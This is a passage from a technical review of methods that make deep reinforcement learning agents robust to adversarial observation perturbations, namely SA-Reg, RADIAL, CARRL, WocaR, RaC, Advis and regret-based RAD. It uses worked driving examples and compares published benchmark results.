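An ordinary gradient search for the maximum never moves if it starts from the true state, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero at z = s. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or minimise an upper bound from convex relaxation. According to Andam and colleagues, the published code for the noisy search made the noise far too small, so the search hardly leaves the true state early in training, when the budget is tiny. Later projects built on the same code and repeated the error, so some published results may understate what SA-Reg can do.

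The penalty still worked well in the 2020 tests. In Humanoid, which has 376 observation coordinates, the noisy-search version raised the return without an attack from 5271 to 6624 and the return under the strongest of five attacks from 884 to 6074. None of the five attacks used a fully trained attacker like SA-RL.

SA-Reg penalizes changes of action regardless of their consequences. Switching between two equally good lanes on an empty road incurs a large penalty, while a slight change of steering on a narrow bridge incurs a small one, even though it is more dangerous. The penalty is also computed one state at a time, so it doesn't account for whether a wrong action now would leave the agent trapped later.

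### RADIAL: minimising a worst-case loss

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, take the cost of a changed action into account. Their method, RADIAL, minimises

L = κ L_nominal + (1 − κ) L_adversarial,

where L_nominal is the usual training loss and κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

For PPO, the second term is an upper bound on the loss that any observation in N(s) could cause. It depends on the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is positive when an action turned out better than the policy's average. Suppose a car brakes with probability 0.7, and the bounds on this probability under false observations are 0.5 and 0.9. RADIAL computes the loss using 0.5 if braking had a positive advantage and 0.9 if the advantage was negative. Training therefore raises the lower bound on the probability of good actions and reduces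 the upper bound for bad ones.

This can be too pessimistic because the bounds treat each action separately. One false observation might make braking unlikely and another might make swerving likely, but the attacker can show only one at a time.

For a DQN, Oikarinen and colleagues found that a different loss worked better. It penalises overlap between the range of values for the action taken, a, and the range for each alternative, b:

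L_adversarial = Σ_b [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] × max(0, Q_high(b) − Q_low(a) + margin).

Q_high and Q_low are the upper and lower bounds on Q over N(s), and the margin is half the difference in the first bracket. Alternatives that have a higher estimated value than a count as zero. The loss puts most weight on mistakes that would sacrifice a lot of value. Suppose a has a value of 10 and a lower bound of 9. An alternative worth 9.8, with an upper bound of 10.8, overlaps with a by 1.8 but adds only 0.2 × (1.8 + 0.1) = 0.38 to the loss. An alternative worth 4, with an upper bound of 9.5, overlaps by only 0.5 but adds 6 × (0.5 + 3) = 21.

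In Atari games, RADIAL often protected agents against attacks with larger budgets than the one used in training. Oikarinen and colleagues trained RoadRunner agents with a budget of 1/255 and attacked them with PGD. At an attack budget of 3/255, the RADIAL agent scored 39,560 and the SA-Reg agent scored 20,170. At 5/255, they scored 23,820 and 3,350. RADIAL took 17 hours and SA-Reg took 35, including the ordinary training beforehand.

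The same bounds can test an agent without a particular attack. At each step, the "greedy worst-case reward" test considers every action that the bounds leave possible and takes the one the agent values least. In RoadRunner, with perturbations of up to 1/255, the SA-Reg agent scored 44,300 under PGD but zero on this test, while RADIAL scored over 44,000 on both. SA-Reg's high score under PGD therefore fell well short of a guarantee of robustness, though the zero doesn't prove that a real attack could reduce its score to nothing, because loose bounds can include actions that no observation would trigger.

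RADIAL measures harm by the ordinary advantage, which assumes that nobody attacks after the current step. A car following another closely may look safe by this measure even though one more false observation would cause a crash.

### CARRL: choosing cautiously at run time

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced CARRL, which leaves training unchanged and adds a new rule for choosing actions to a DQN that has already learned its task. Like proactive objectives, CARRL protects against every perturbation in a stated set, but it isn't strictly one of them because it has no training objective.

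An ordinary DQN trusts the observation z, whereas CARRL considers every true state within ε of it. For each action it computes a lower bound, Q_low(z, a), on the action's value over all those states, and then takes

a = argmax Q_low(z, a).

This is a maximin rule, apart from any slack in the bounds. Everett and colleagues illustrate it with a robot avoiding a pedestrian whose reported position is slightly wrong. An ordinary agent steers into a space that looks empty and hits the pedestrian, while CARRL allows for all the positions the pedestrian might occupy. The learned values also reflect how pedestrians move and whether they tend to make way, so the effect differs from drawing a larger circle around the pedestrian.

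The budget can differ between readings, which matters when one is a position and another a speed. If a sensor's errors follow a bell curve, the designer might set that sensor's ε to two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of its errors.

CARRL also reports how far its choice may be from the best one. If Q_high is the matching upper bound, the value lost by not knowing the true state is at most

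max Q_high(z, a) − Q_low(z, a_CARRL),

where the maximum runs over all actions. This certificate is only as good as the learned values. The network learned Q without attacks, and Q(s, a) assumes that the agent will see the truth from the next step onwards. An attacker who strikes at every step can therefore push the actual return below the supposed lower bound. The rule also needs a short list of actions to compare, so it doesn't apply directly to continuous steering.

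### WocaR: learning a worst-case value

WocaR, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, deals with later attacks by learning a second value function. For each state, output bounds give the set of actions that some observation in N(s) might make the agent take. Call this set B(s). WocaR then trains a network, Q_wc, towards the target

r + γ min Q_wc(s′, b), with b in B(s′),

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. An ordinary target uses the action the agent would normally take in s′. This one uses the worst action an attacker could induce there. The minimum appears again in the target for the following state, so Q_wc takes account of attacks at every later step. The agent never has to act on a false observation to learn it.

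Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 for following closely or 0.5 for keeping its distance, with γ = 0.9. In normal driving, the next state is worth 8 after following closely and 7 after keeping its distance. Under attack, those values fall to 1 and 6. The ordinary targets are 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 and 0.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8, so following closely looks better. The worst-case targets are 1.9 and 5.9, so keeping its distance looks better. An agent that learns the worst-case values can avoid situations where an attack would be dangerous. Neither SA-Reg nor RADIAL directly trains an agent to do this.

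The policy's loss combines the ordinary advantage with Q_wc. WocaR adds SA-Reg, with more weight on states where the gap between the ordinary value and the lowest worst-case value is large. SA-Reg is important because the agent can use Q_wc to identify the safe action, but Q_wc doesn't stop a false observation from changing that action.

Andam and colleagues found that the original code differs from this description. It leaves out the state weights, and it computes B(s) with a budget of 0.01 in every environment, although the usual test budgets are 0.05 to 0.15. The worst-case values in the original experiments were therefore computed for much weaker attackers than those used in the tests.

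Even with the right budget, Q_wc is an estimate. It is trained on ordinary experience, which contains little data on harmful actions that the agent rarely takes or on states that only an attack would lead to. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar minimum against attackers who alter the agent's actions, and proves that an exact version of the procedure converges to the best policy.

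### Why the methods work better together

Andam and colleagues put SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR into one framework. They derived an upper bound on the same quantity, J_nom − J_worst, for each method:

- SA-Reg: c × average of D
- RADIAL: −[1/(1 − γ)] × average of A(s, a_attacked) + c′ × average of D
- WocaR: −[1/(1 − γ)] × average of A_wc(s, a) + 2c × average of D

Here c is the constant from the SA-Reg theorem, and c′ is a similar constant based on the largest advantage instead of the largest reward. The action a_attacked comes from the policy under attack, and a comes from the same policy without an attack. A_wc is the advantage computed from worst-case values. D is now the distance between the agent's normal action probabilities and its action probabilities under the worst attack. This distance is never more than the D(s) that SA-Reg penalises.

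Each bound contains the SA-Reg distance in addition to its own term. RADIAL's own term measures how harmful the attacked actions are in the states of an ordinary episode, but an attacked agent soon reaches other states, and the distance term accounts for this. If the agent minimised only RADIAL's term, the distance term could stay large. Adding SA-Reg reduces both terms, and in the experiments of Andam and colleagues it made RADIAL and WocaR agents more robust.

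The argument is weaker for WocaR. The paper's appendix shows that the average of A_wc(s, a), divided by 1 − γ, equals the gap J_nom − J_worst. WocaR's bound therefore limits the gap to at most 2c × D minus the gap itself, which rearranges to the SA-Reg bound. This confirms that SA-Reg limits the gap but gives no separate reason to include WocaR's own term. The car example gives a better reason, which is that WocaR's term steers the agent towards actions with good worst-case consequences, while SA-Reg makes it harder for an attacker to change those actions.

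An agent can also have a small gap between its returns with and without an attack and still perform poorly. An agent that always stops earns the same poor return in both cases, so its gap is zero. The penalties are useful only when combined with the ordinary goal of earning reward, and the result depends heavily on their weight.

### Tuning the penalty during training

Most methods add a penalty with a fixed weight λ, which researchers choose by training many agents and comparing them. Andam and colleagues instead treat robustness as a constraint, in a family of methods they call RaC. The agent maximises J_nom subject to

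J_nom − J_worst ≤ η |J_nom|,

where η is the share of its return that the designer is willing to lose under attack. With a nominal return of 4000 and η = 0.2, the limit is 800.

J_worst is unknown, so the program replaces the left-hand side with one of the upper bounds, C. After each batch of experience it updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + ν (C − η |J_nom|)),

where ν controls the speed. If the bound exceeds the limit, λ rises and the next update puts more effort into robustness. Once the bound is below the limit, λ falls and the agent can pursue reward more freely. RaC-SA uses the SA-Reg bound and RaC-Radial the RADIAL one. A third version, RaC-Mono, has no fixed limit and instead requires that the worst-case return doesn't fall from one update to the next.

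In practice the constraint is only approximate. The program estimates the largest reward or advantage from recent experience, leaves out some terms of the bounds, rescales the gradients so that the very large constants don't outweigh the reward, and caps λ. The bounds are so loose that C may stay above the limit even for a fairly robust agent, in which case λ would rise to its cap and act like a fixed weight again. Andam and colleagues still had to search over the cap, the learning rates and η, so the method may reduce tuning but doesn't eliminate it.

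### Advis: reweighting ordinary episodes

WocaR needs an extra network to estimate the worst-case return. Adversarial importance sampling (Advis), from another 2026 paper by Andam and colleagues, estimates this return from episodes the agent has already collected without an attack.

Suppose a single decision determines whether a car's trip succeeds, for a reward of 10, or ends in a crash, for a reward of 0. The car makes the good decision with probability 0.8 and the bad one with probability 0.2, so its average return is 8. Within the output bounds, an attacker could change these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Advis therefore weights each successful trip by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each crash by 0.4/0.2 = 2. It can then estimate the return under attack as 0.8 × 0.75 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 × 0 = 6 without generating an attack.

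Over many steps, the weight of an episode is the product of these ratios:

ρ = Π π_wc(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ).

Here π_old is the policy that collected the data, and π_wc gives the worst-case probabilities, which Advis computes as RADIAL does. The product lets the estimate reflect attacks that build up over time. Training can then maximise the estimated worst-case return, penalise any difference between it and the nominal return, or penalise only a shortfall from the nominal return.

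The product also causes the main difficulty. If every ratio is 0.99, the weight of a 1000-step episode is about 0.00004, and if every ratio is 1.01, it is about 21,000. A few episodes can then dominate the estimate. Andam and colleagues raise the budget slowly and use short stretches of each episode, though this limits how many future steps the method can take into account. Some versions also divide by the sum of the weights, which adds a little bias but makes the estimate much steadier.

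Advis can only reweight episodes that happened. If the agent has never driven off a bridge, no episode shows how much reward it would lose to an attack that made it do so. The worst-case probabilities also share RADIAL's pessimism and its reliance on the ordinary advantage. For continuous actions, they needn't add up to one, so the estimate doesn't correspond exactly to any real attacker.

### The car with three lanes again

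In the car and obstacle example, training against one attack taught the car to swerve, which failed when the obstacle was on the right. Under a maximin rule, the car compares actions by their worst reward across every position that the report "middle" allows. The worst reward is 6 for driving slowly and at most 1 for any other action, so the car drives slowly. Nobody has to think of the attack that hides an obstacle on the right, because the neighbourhood already includes that position.

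The car needn't drive slowly all the time. The attacker can shift the report by only one lane, so "left" rules out an obstacle on the right and "right" rules out one on the left. The table gives the worst reward for each action:

| Report | Possible positions | Fast | Swerve | Slow | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left, middle | 0 | 8 | 6 | 1 | Swerve |
| Middle | All three | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | Slow |
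| Right | Middle, right | 10 | 0 | 6 | 1 | Fast |

If the three positions are equally common and nobody attacks, this car earns 8.3 on average, compared with 9.3 for a car that trusts every report. Under the most harmful attack, its lowest reward is 6, compared with 0 for the trusting car. But both cars average 6.3 under that attack, because the trusting car does badly only when the obstacle is on the left. Maximin protects against the worst outcome but may not improve the average. It also ignores regret, which is how much better another action would have been.

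By contrast, SA-Reg with a very strong penalty makes the car take the same action regardless of the report. The car always drives fast, because that is the best single action on average. An attacker can then no longer influence the car, but the car hits every obstacle on the left, whether or not it is attacked.

### What the neighbourhood covers and what it costs

Attackers who stay within N(s) differ only in which observation they choose at each step. A bound that holds for every observation in N(s) therefore covers them all, and the designer doesn't need a list of attack categories. These methods aim to reduce W(M) directly, while reactive training reduces only W(G).

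These methods don't make an agent fully robust. The SA-Reg theorem covers attackers who plan ahead, but its guarantee is too loose to be of much use. RADIAL and CARRL control the current step much better than the steps after it. Training also computes bounds only for states the agent visits, and a policy that is stable in those states may be unstable in others. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defence" because their training provides no certificate for new data. CARRL, however, does compute new bounds for each observation it receives.

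The cost in nominal return varies a great deal. Oikarinen and colleagues compared three kinds of PPO agent with no attack and under the MAD attack:

| Environment | Training | No attack | MAD, ε = 0.075 | MAD, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Ordinary PPO | 5566 | 5179 | 1484 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-Reg | 4175 | 4178 | 4173 |
| HalfCheetah | RADIAL | 4724 | 4480 | 4009 |
| Walker2d | Ordinary PPO | 3635 | 1283 | 670 |
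| Walker2d | SA-Reg | 3776 | 3264 | 3652 |
| Walker2d | RADIAL | 5252 | 4475 | 3895 |
| Hopper | Ordinary PPO | 2741 | 1524 | 970 |
| Hopper | SA-Reg | 3585 | 3165 | 2248 |
| Hopper | RADIAL | 3738 | 3252 | 2499 |

In HalfCheetah, without an attack, RADIAL's return was 15% lower than the ordinary agent's and SA-Reg's was 25% lower, and the defended agents outperformed the ordinary one only at the larger attack budget. In Walker2d and Hopper, both defended agents did better than the ordinary one even without an attack. A steadier policy may perform better in those tasks, though each figure comes from a single trained agent and ordinary PPO varies a lot between runs.

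RADIAL also lowered scores in two video games with randomly generated levels. On the levels used for training, the score fell from 8.3 to 7.1 in CoinRun and from 8.7 to 6.6 in Jumper. On new levels, the score stayed the same in CoinRun and fell only from 4.2 to 3.9 in Jumper, so some of the lost skill may have applied only to the training levels.

Making an agent robust to a larger attack budget generally lowers its reward without an attack further, because the neighbourhood contains more states that require different actions. If the attacker could shift the car's report by two lanes, any report could come from any of the three positions, so the maximin car would always drive slowly. Its average reward without an attack would fall from 8.3 to 6.3.

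## What does the regret objective do, and how well did it perform?

A maximin agent gives up some reward even when nobody attacks, because it always prepares for the worst case. Belaire and colleagues proposed regret as a less cautious objective. They argue that penalties such as SA-Reg and RADIAL make successful attacks rarer, but that the attacks that do succeed still cause great harm. Their regret-based adversarial defence (RAD) tries to keep the agent out of situations where a false observation would do serious harm.

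Researchers had already used regret to prepare agents for natural variation in an environment, but Belaire and colleagues know of no earlier work that used it against deliberate attacks.

### Two meanings of regret

For an agent that faces an attacker μ and observes z, Belaire and colleagues define

regret(z) = V(z) − V_μ(z).

V(z) is the agent's expected return if z is true and nobody attacks. V_μ(z) is the same agent's expected return if μ chose z and keeps attacking.

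Both terms use the same policy, so this regret measures a drop in performance. Classical regret is the reward of the best available action minus the reward of the action taken. If the three-lane car always stops, an attack can't lower its reward of 1, so the drop in performance is zero. But its classical regret is 9 whenever it could have driven fast for a reward of 10.

The largest drop in return that any attacker can cause is almost equal to J_nom − J_worst, the gap that the SA-Reg theorem bounds. The only difference is that Belaire and colleagues compute both returns from the same starting observation rather than the same true state. RAD therefore differs from SA-Reg mainly in how it approximates the gap.

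### Why training can't minimise regret directly

A minimax regret policy minimizes the largest regret over all attackers. Finding one is impractical, partly because there are too many attackers to check. An attacker's policy specifies which observation to show in each state. Ten states with three possible observations each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 attackers, and continuous sensor readings allow infinitely many. Training against only a few of them would have the same weakness as reactive training.

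Methods like DQN also rely on optimal substructure, which means that the best plan from now on contains the best plan from the next step on. The largest regret doesn't have this property. The agent must pick one action for each observation, but an attacker can show the same observation in several true states, so a change that helps in one state may hurt in another. Changing a later action can also change which attacker is worst for the whole episode.

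PPO doesn't need optimal substructure, but it does require calculating how a small change in the policy would affect the largest regret. That would mean simulating many combinations of attacked steps, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with episode length.

### Deriving CCER

Belaire and colleagues replace regret with an approximation, cumulative contradictory expected regret (CCER). "Contradictory" refers to the fact that the best action for the observed state may be the wrong one for the true state. To derive it, let a be the action the agent takes on seeing z, and let s be the true state. Writing out one step of both values gives

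regret(z) = R(z, a) − R(s, a) + γ [E V(z′) − E V_μ(z″)].

R is the reward for a single step, and E is an average over what may happen next. The next observation is z′ if z was true and nobody attacks, and z″ if s was true and μ attacks again.

CCER makes two simplifications. It replaces R(s, a) with the lowest reward that action a could earn in any state in N(z), which removes the attacker from the formula. It also assumes that the next state follows from z, as though z were true. The term in brackets then becomes the same quantity one step later:

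CCER(z) = R(z, a) − min R(s, a) + γ E CCER(z′), with s in N(z).

The first two terms give the most reward the agent could lose at this step if the observation were false. CCER sums these losses over time and gives less weight to later ones.

A step's possible loss depends only on the current observation and action, so whatever the agent does now, a better plan for later steps lowers the total. This restores optimal substructure. Minimising CCER is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step has a loss instead of a reward.

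Because CCER accumulates possible losses over time, the agent has a reason to avoid danger early. For example, a car can overtake through a narrow gap or wait for an open road, and neither choice risks any reward at this step. At the next step, a false position reading could reduce its reward by 10 points in the gap but only 1 on the open road. With γ = 0.9, CCER is 9 for the gap and 0.9 for waiting, so the car waits.

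The second simplification can hide a delayed loss, however. Suppose a car misreads its lane and takes the exit for a closed bridge. Its immediate reward is the same as on the correct road, so CCER records no loss. CCER then continues as if the car's reading had been true, so it never counts the loss from reaching the bridge. WocaR's worst-case value does account for the states that follow a harmful action, although it may estimate their value badly. Belaire and colleagues prove that standard methods can minimise CCER, but they don't prove how close it is to the actual regret.

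### CCER alone tells the car to stop

The table compares the two kinds of regret for the three-lane car when the sensor reports "middle" and the obstacle may be in any lane.

| Action | Classical regret, obstacle left | Obstacle middle | Obstacle right | Largest classical regret | CCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Swerve | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Slow | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
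| Stop | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Classical minimax regret and maximin both select driving slowly. CCER selects stopping, because a stopped car always earns 1 and its reward cannot fall. Used alone, CCER is therefore more cautious than maximin, the rule it was meant to improve on.

CCER also doesn't measure danger that the agent can already see. If the sensor reports "left", driving fast earns 0 when the report is true and 10 when the obstacle is really in the middle. The result can't be worse if the report is false, so CCER is zero, even when the car is about to hit an obstacle it has correctly observed. When the report is "left" or "right", CCER is zero for all four actions, so it can't help the agent choose between them.

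The agent therefore has to consider ordinary reward as well. The simplest way is to subtract CCER from the value, multiplied by a weight β that sets the degree of caution. For a single step this gives

R(z, a) − β [R(z, a) − min R(s, a)] = (1 − β) R(z, a) + β min R(s, a).

The right-hand side blends the observed reward with the worst reward. At β = 0 the agent uses only the observed reward, and at β = 1 it follows the maximin rule. For the report "middle", driving fast scores 10 − 10β and driving slowly scores 7 − β, so the car slows down once β exceeds 1/3.

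Over a whole episode, the same blend applies to each reward along the path the agent would take without an attack, provided the value and CCER describe the same policy. The combined objective is less cautious than maximin because it gives some weight to nominal reward. A designer could get the same effect without using regret by blending nominal and worst-case reward directly.

### RAD-DRN

RAD-DRN, short for RAD with deep regret networks, adapts DQN. Its network predicts future regret for each action instead of future reward, and the agent takes the action with the lowest prediction. After each step, the program computes the possible loss c = R(z, a) − min R(s, a) and stores it along with the observation, the action and the next observation. It then trains the network on random batches of stored steps, towards the target

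c + γ min CCER(z′, a′),

where the minimum runs over the next actions a′. As in an ordinary DQN, a slightly older copy of the network supplies the target, which makes training steadier.

The program samples ten states to find the lowest reward in N(z). Belaire and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 samples and found ten sufficient. A small sample can easily miss a rare danger, though. If a loss occurs only when two sensor readings are both in the worst tenth of their range, each random sample has a 1% chance of finding it, and ten samples have about a 10% chance. RAD-DRN therefore covers the neighbourhood only approximately, unlike RADIAL and WocaR, whose output bounds cover every observation in it.

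Minimising CCER alone can make the agent too cautious, so RAD-DRN has a final stage that also accounts for value. Belaire and colleagues first train an ordinary DQN and a regret network separately. They then train another DQN for 500 episodes, without attacks, to choose at each step between the action with the highest value and the action with the lowest CCER. This last DQN maximises value minus β times CCER.

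This restriction rules out the best compromise in the car example. For the report "middle", driving fast has the highest value and stopping has the lowest CCER, so RAD-DRN never drives slowly, even though driving slowly would have the highest combined score for every β from 1/3 to 1. Instead, it drives fast until β exceeds 0.9 and then stops. RAD-DRN chooses well for the other two reports. CCER is zero for every action in both cases, so it picks the action with the highest ordinary value, which is swerving for "left" and driving fast for "right".

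### RAD-PPO

RAD-PPO adjusts the policy directly. The CCER of a policy at z is the average over its actions,

CCER(z) = Σₐ π(a | z) CCER(z, a).

Belaire and colleagues derive the gradient of this quantity, which has the same form as the usual policy gradient with regret in place of reward. They then define an advantage,

A_CCER(z, a) = −[CCER(z, a) − CCER(z)].

If an action has a CCER of 3 and the policy's average is 5, the action's advantage is 2, so PPO makes it more likely.

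This formula has no term for ordinary reward, and a car trained on it alone would learn to stop. The trained robots still earned high returns, so their training must have rewarded progress somehow. The only further detail in the appendix is that a DQN attached to RAD-PPO estimates the lowest reward among the neighbouring states.

Belaire and colleagues later published a method that multiplies a similar regret term by 0.2 and subtracts it from the ordinary advantage. They write that RAD used the same weight, so RAD-PPO may have combined reward and regret in much the same way. If that weight works like β, it is too small to change the car's behaviour. Driving fast would score 8 and driving slowly 6.8, so the car would still drive fast and would earn nothing if the obstacle were on the left. A weight of 0.2 changes an agent's choice only if a safer action avoids a large loss and gives up little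 reward.

### RAD-CHT

RAD-CHT uses CCER in reactive training and borrows from cognitive hierarchy theory, a model in economics in which each player assumes that the others reason less deeply. The agent and the attacker both start at level 0, where they act at random. At level 1, the agent learns to minimise its regret against the random attacker, and the attacker learns to minimise the random agent's return.

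At each higher level k, both sides train against a mixture of opponents from all the lower levels. The weights follow a Poisson distribution with mean k − 1. At level 3, for example, the opponent comes from level 0 with probability 20% and from levels 1 and 2 with probability 40% each. Keeping the lower levels in the mixture should make the agent less likely to forget old attacks.

The agent computes its regret from the average reward under these attackers, not from the lowest reward in N(z), so it can miss the same danger as other reactive methods. Suppose every attacker shows the car "middle" when the obstacle is on the left. Swerving then loses one point (from 9 to 8), and so does driving slowly (from 7 to 6). The two actions have the same regret, although swerving earns nothing if the obstacle is on the right.

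### Results in driving

Belaire and colleagues tested the agents on four driving tasks, three simulated robots and four Atari games. They averaged each score over 500 episodes, ten for each of 50 random seeds. The appendix mentions these seeds where it describes testing, so there may not have been 50 separately trained agents.

In the driving tasks, the agent observes the positions, speeds and headings of nearby vehicles and earns reward for staying in the fast lane without crashing. One attack was PGD with a budget of 3/255. The other, the "worst-case policy" attack, uses an attacker trained by Q-learning against each agent to slightly shift the position of a nearby vehicle. Its neighbourhood had a radius about 20% larger than the one used in training, so it tests a slightly larger budget but not a new category of attack.

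On the motorway task, RADIAL's score fell from 28.55 without an attack to 2.42 under the worst-case policy attack. WocaR's fell from 21.49 to 6.15, and RAD-PPO's fell only from 21.01 to 20.59. The table gives the lower of each agent's scores under the two attacks.

| Training | Motorway | Merging | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 3.68 | 6.97 | 8.97 | 1.31 |
| Ordinary PPO | 13.63 | 10.20 | 9.09 | 3.62 |
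| CARRL | 4.86 | 12.02 | 5.92 | 7.50 |
| RADIAL | 2.42 | 11.04 | 5.33 | 2.40 |
| WocaR | 6.15 | 11.71 | 6.05 | 3.26 |
| RAD-DRN | 18.80 | 11.77 | 9.18 | 9.68 |
| RAD-PPO | 20.02 | 11.72 | 8.98 | 9.62 |
| RAD-CHT | 21.10 | 13.01 | 9.12 | 4.50 |

RAD's advantage on the motorway is too large to come from the choice of training algorithm alone. RADIAL and WocaR used DQN for driving, and undefended DQN was much weaker on this task than undefended PPO. But RAD-DRN is also based on DQN, and it scored 22.65 under the worst-case policy attack. Its score of 18.8 under PGD is less certain because the standard deviation is 24.6.

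Results on the other tasks were more mixed. Belaire and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that all three RAD methods beat the other defences in every driving environment. CARRL did better than RAD-DRN and RAD-PPO in merging under PGD, and better than all three RAD methods in the roundabout under the worst-case policy attack. At the intersection, RAD-CHT earned only 4.52 without an attack, compared with about 10 for most agents, so it had apparently failed to learn the task. The roundabout is a weak test of robustness, since the undefended agents lost very little there.

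### Results for robots and video games

For the simulated robots, Belaire and colleagues used MAD with a budget of 0.15 and PGD with a stated budget of 5/255, or about 0.02.

| Training | Hopper, MAD | Hopper, PGD | HalfCheetah, MAD | HalfCheetah, PGD | Walker2d, MAD | Walker2d, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 970 | 36 | 1483 | −27 | 680 | 730 |
| RADIAL | 2401 | 3070 | 4008 | 3911 | 3895 | 3480 |
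| WocaR | 1510 | 2647 | 3530 | 3475 | 3928 | 3944 |
| RAD-PPO | 2783 | 3110 | 4240 | 4022 | 3922 | 4136 |
| RAD-CHT | 2910 | 3055 | 4180 | 3934 | 4228 | 4009 |

RAD-PPO beat RADIAL in every comparison under attack, but often narrowly. Its lead was 16% in Hopper under MAD, 19% in Walker2d under PGD, and between 1% and 6% elsewhere. Without an attack, RADIAL earned more in all three environments, and RAD-PPO's return in HalfCheetah was 20% below that of ordinary PPO. RAD-PPO's returns in Hopper and Walker2d were above those of ordinary PPO, but 16% and 5% below those of the stronger PPO agents reported in the later paper, which earned 4128 and 5002.

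RAD-PPO did best in the Atari games. The table again shows the lower of two scores, one under the worst-case policy attack and one under PGD at 5/255.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −20 | 2 | 0 | 10,003 |
| CARRL | 6 | 15.4 | 790 | 22,100 |
| RADIAL | 11 | 24 | 997 | 23,119 |
| WocaR | 18.7 | 19.8 | 1154 | 12,750 |
| RAD-DRN | 14 | 27.7 | 1170 | 27,150 |
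| RAD-PPO | 20.1 | 29 | 1301 | 33,960 |

RAD-DRN was weakest on Pong, where it scored 14 under PGD while RADIAL kept the maximum score of 21. Belaire and colleagues explain that regret is uninformative when rewards are rare or similar. In Pong, the reward is zero except when someone wins a point, so at most steps the neighbouring states all earn the same reward and CCER measures no loss. RAD-PPO still scored 20.8 with the same rewards. The paper attributes this to PPO, but undefended PPO fell to −19 under the same attack, so PPO can't be the whole explanation.

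In these games, the worst-case policy attack shifts the whole screen up or down by several pixels. This changes many pixels by far more than 3/255, the neighbourhood radius that the appendix gives for training. RAD-PPO's high scores would then show that it also resisted a kind of perturbation that its objective didn't cover. RADIAL and WocaR also kept much of their performance, so this resistance isn't unique to the regret objective.

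### How demanding were the attacks?

Belaire and colleagues let the attackers act only at every second step in the driving tests and every fifth step in the Atari tests, to reduce the number of total failures. They also trained the worst-case attackers for only 10,000 frames each, which the appendix describes as very brief. All the defences faced the same limits, so the comparison between them may still be fair, but the scores probably overstate how well any of them would do against a persistent attacker.

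The descriptions of the attacks also conflict. The later paper by Belaire and colleagues gives the same motorway scores for RADIAL, WocaR and RAD-PPO, but attributes them to MAD instead of the worst-case policy attack. For Hopper, it repeats the PGD scores but gives the attack budget as 0.1, about five times the figure in the original paper. So it is unclear how strong some of the attacks were and whether the motorway attacker planned ahead.

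RAD-CHT is the only reactive method in these tests. Belaire and colleagues also compared RAD-PPO with PA-ATLA, but only under random noise, in the disputed test described earlier. The driving, robot and Atari results can therefore show that regret improves on other proactive objectives, but not that proactive training resists unseen attacks better than ATLA or PA-ATLA does.

### Agents that are often fooled but lose little

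A smaller test on the motorway task supports the argument that an agent can be hard to fool and still be fragile. Belaire and colleagues used the strategically timed attack and counted how often an attempted attack changed the agent's action. All the agents scored about 22 without an attack.

| Training | Score under attack | Attempts that changed the action | Attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
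| RAD-CHT | 20.1 | 60% | 8 |
| RAD-PPO | 18 | 10% | 7 |
| RAD-DRN | 9.9 | 40% | 6 |
| WocaR | 6.63 | 12% | 6 |
| RADIAL | 4.16 | 5% | 6 |

Attacks changed RADIAL's actions least often, yet it scored lowest, while they changed RAD-CHT's actions most often and it scored highest. This makes sense if the RAD agents keep a safe distance from other cars, so a wrong action rarely causes a crash. WocaR and RAD-PPO are the most useful pair to compare, because attacks changed their actions about equally often but RAD-PPO scored nearly three times as much.

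The table lists only six to eight attempts for each agent. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of attempts (5% of six is 0.3), so they may be averages over several episodes. Even then, the RADIAL figures are hard to reconcile with each other. If each of six attempts has a 5% chance of changing the action, about 74% of episodes contain no changed action and should score about 22. The average could then be 4.16 only if the remaining episodes had large negative scores. The percentages and scores may come from different episodes, and the table is better read as an illustration than as a measurement.

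### Attackers that plan ahead

Belaire and colleagues also varied the strength of two strategic attacks. They made the strategically timed attack more frequent and enlarged the perturbations in the "critical point" attack, which looks several steps ahead to find when false observations would harm the agent most. They report that RAD outperformed the other defences in all three groups of tasks. RADIAL performed increasingly badly as the attacks grew stronger, while CARRL kept some of its robustness.

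The advantage nearly disappeared against PA-AD, the learned attacker that chooses harmful actions for the agent to take. In their later paper, Belaire and colleagues trained a PA-AD attacker for 500 episodes against each finished agent:

| Training | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −388 | 427 | 167 | −121 |
| RADIAL | 3441 | 3703 | 2288 | 2567 |
| WocaR | 4148 | 3895 | 2387 | 2779 |
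| RAD-PPO | 4233 | 3864 | 2403 | 2756 |

Against the PA-AD attackers, which plan ahead, RAD-PPO and WocaR scored within about 2% of each other in every environment. Both scored higher than RADIAL, which has no term for attacks at later steps. The similar results are plausible because WocaR and RAD both train the agent to avoid states where future attacks would do a lot of damage. However, the PA-AD attackers may have been weak. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, WocaR scored higher under PA-AD than under MAD, although MAD doesn't plan ahead.

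### Rewards for states the agent never visited

CCER requires the reward that an action would have earned in each neighbouring state, but a simulator normally returns only the reward for the agent's actual state. In the driving tasks, a designer could write the reward as a function of positions and speeds and calculate it for any neighbour. This is harder with images, because when an attacker slightly changes the brightness of a few pixels, the new image usually doesn't correspond to any other state of the game and so has no reward of its own.

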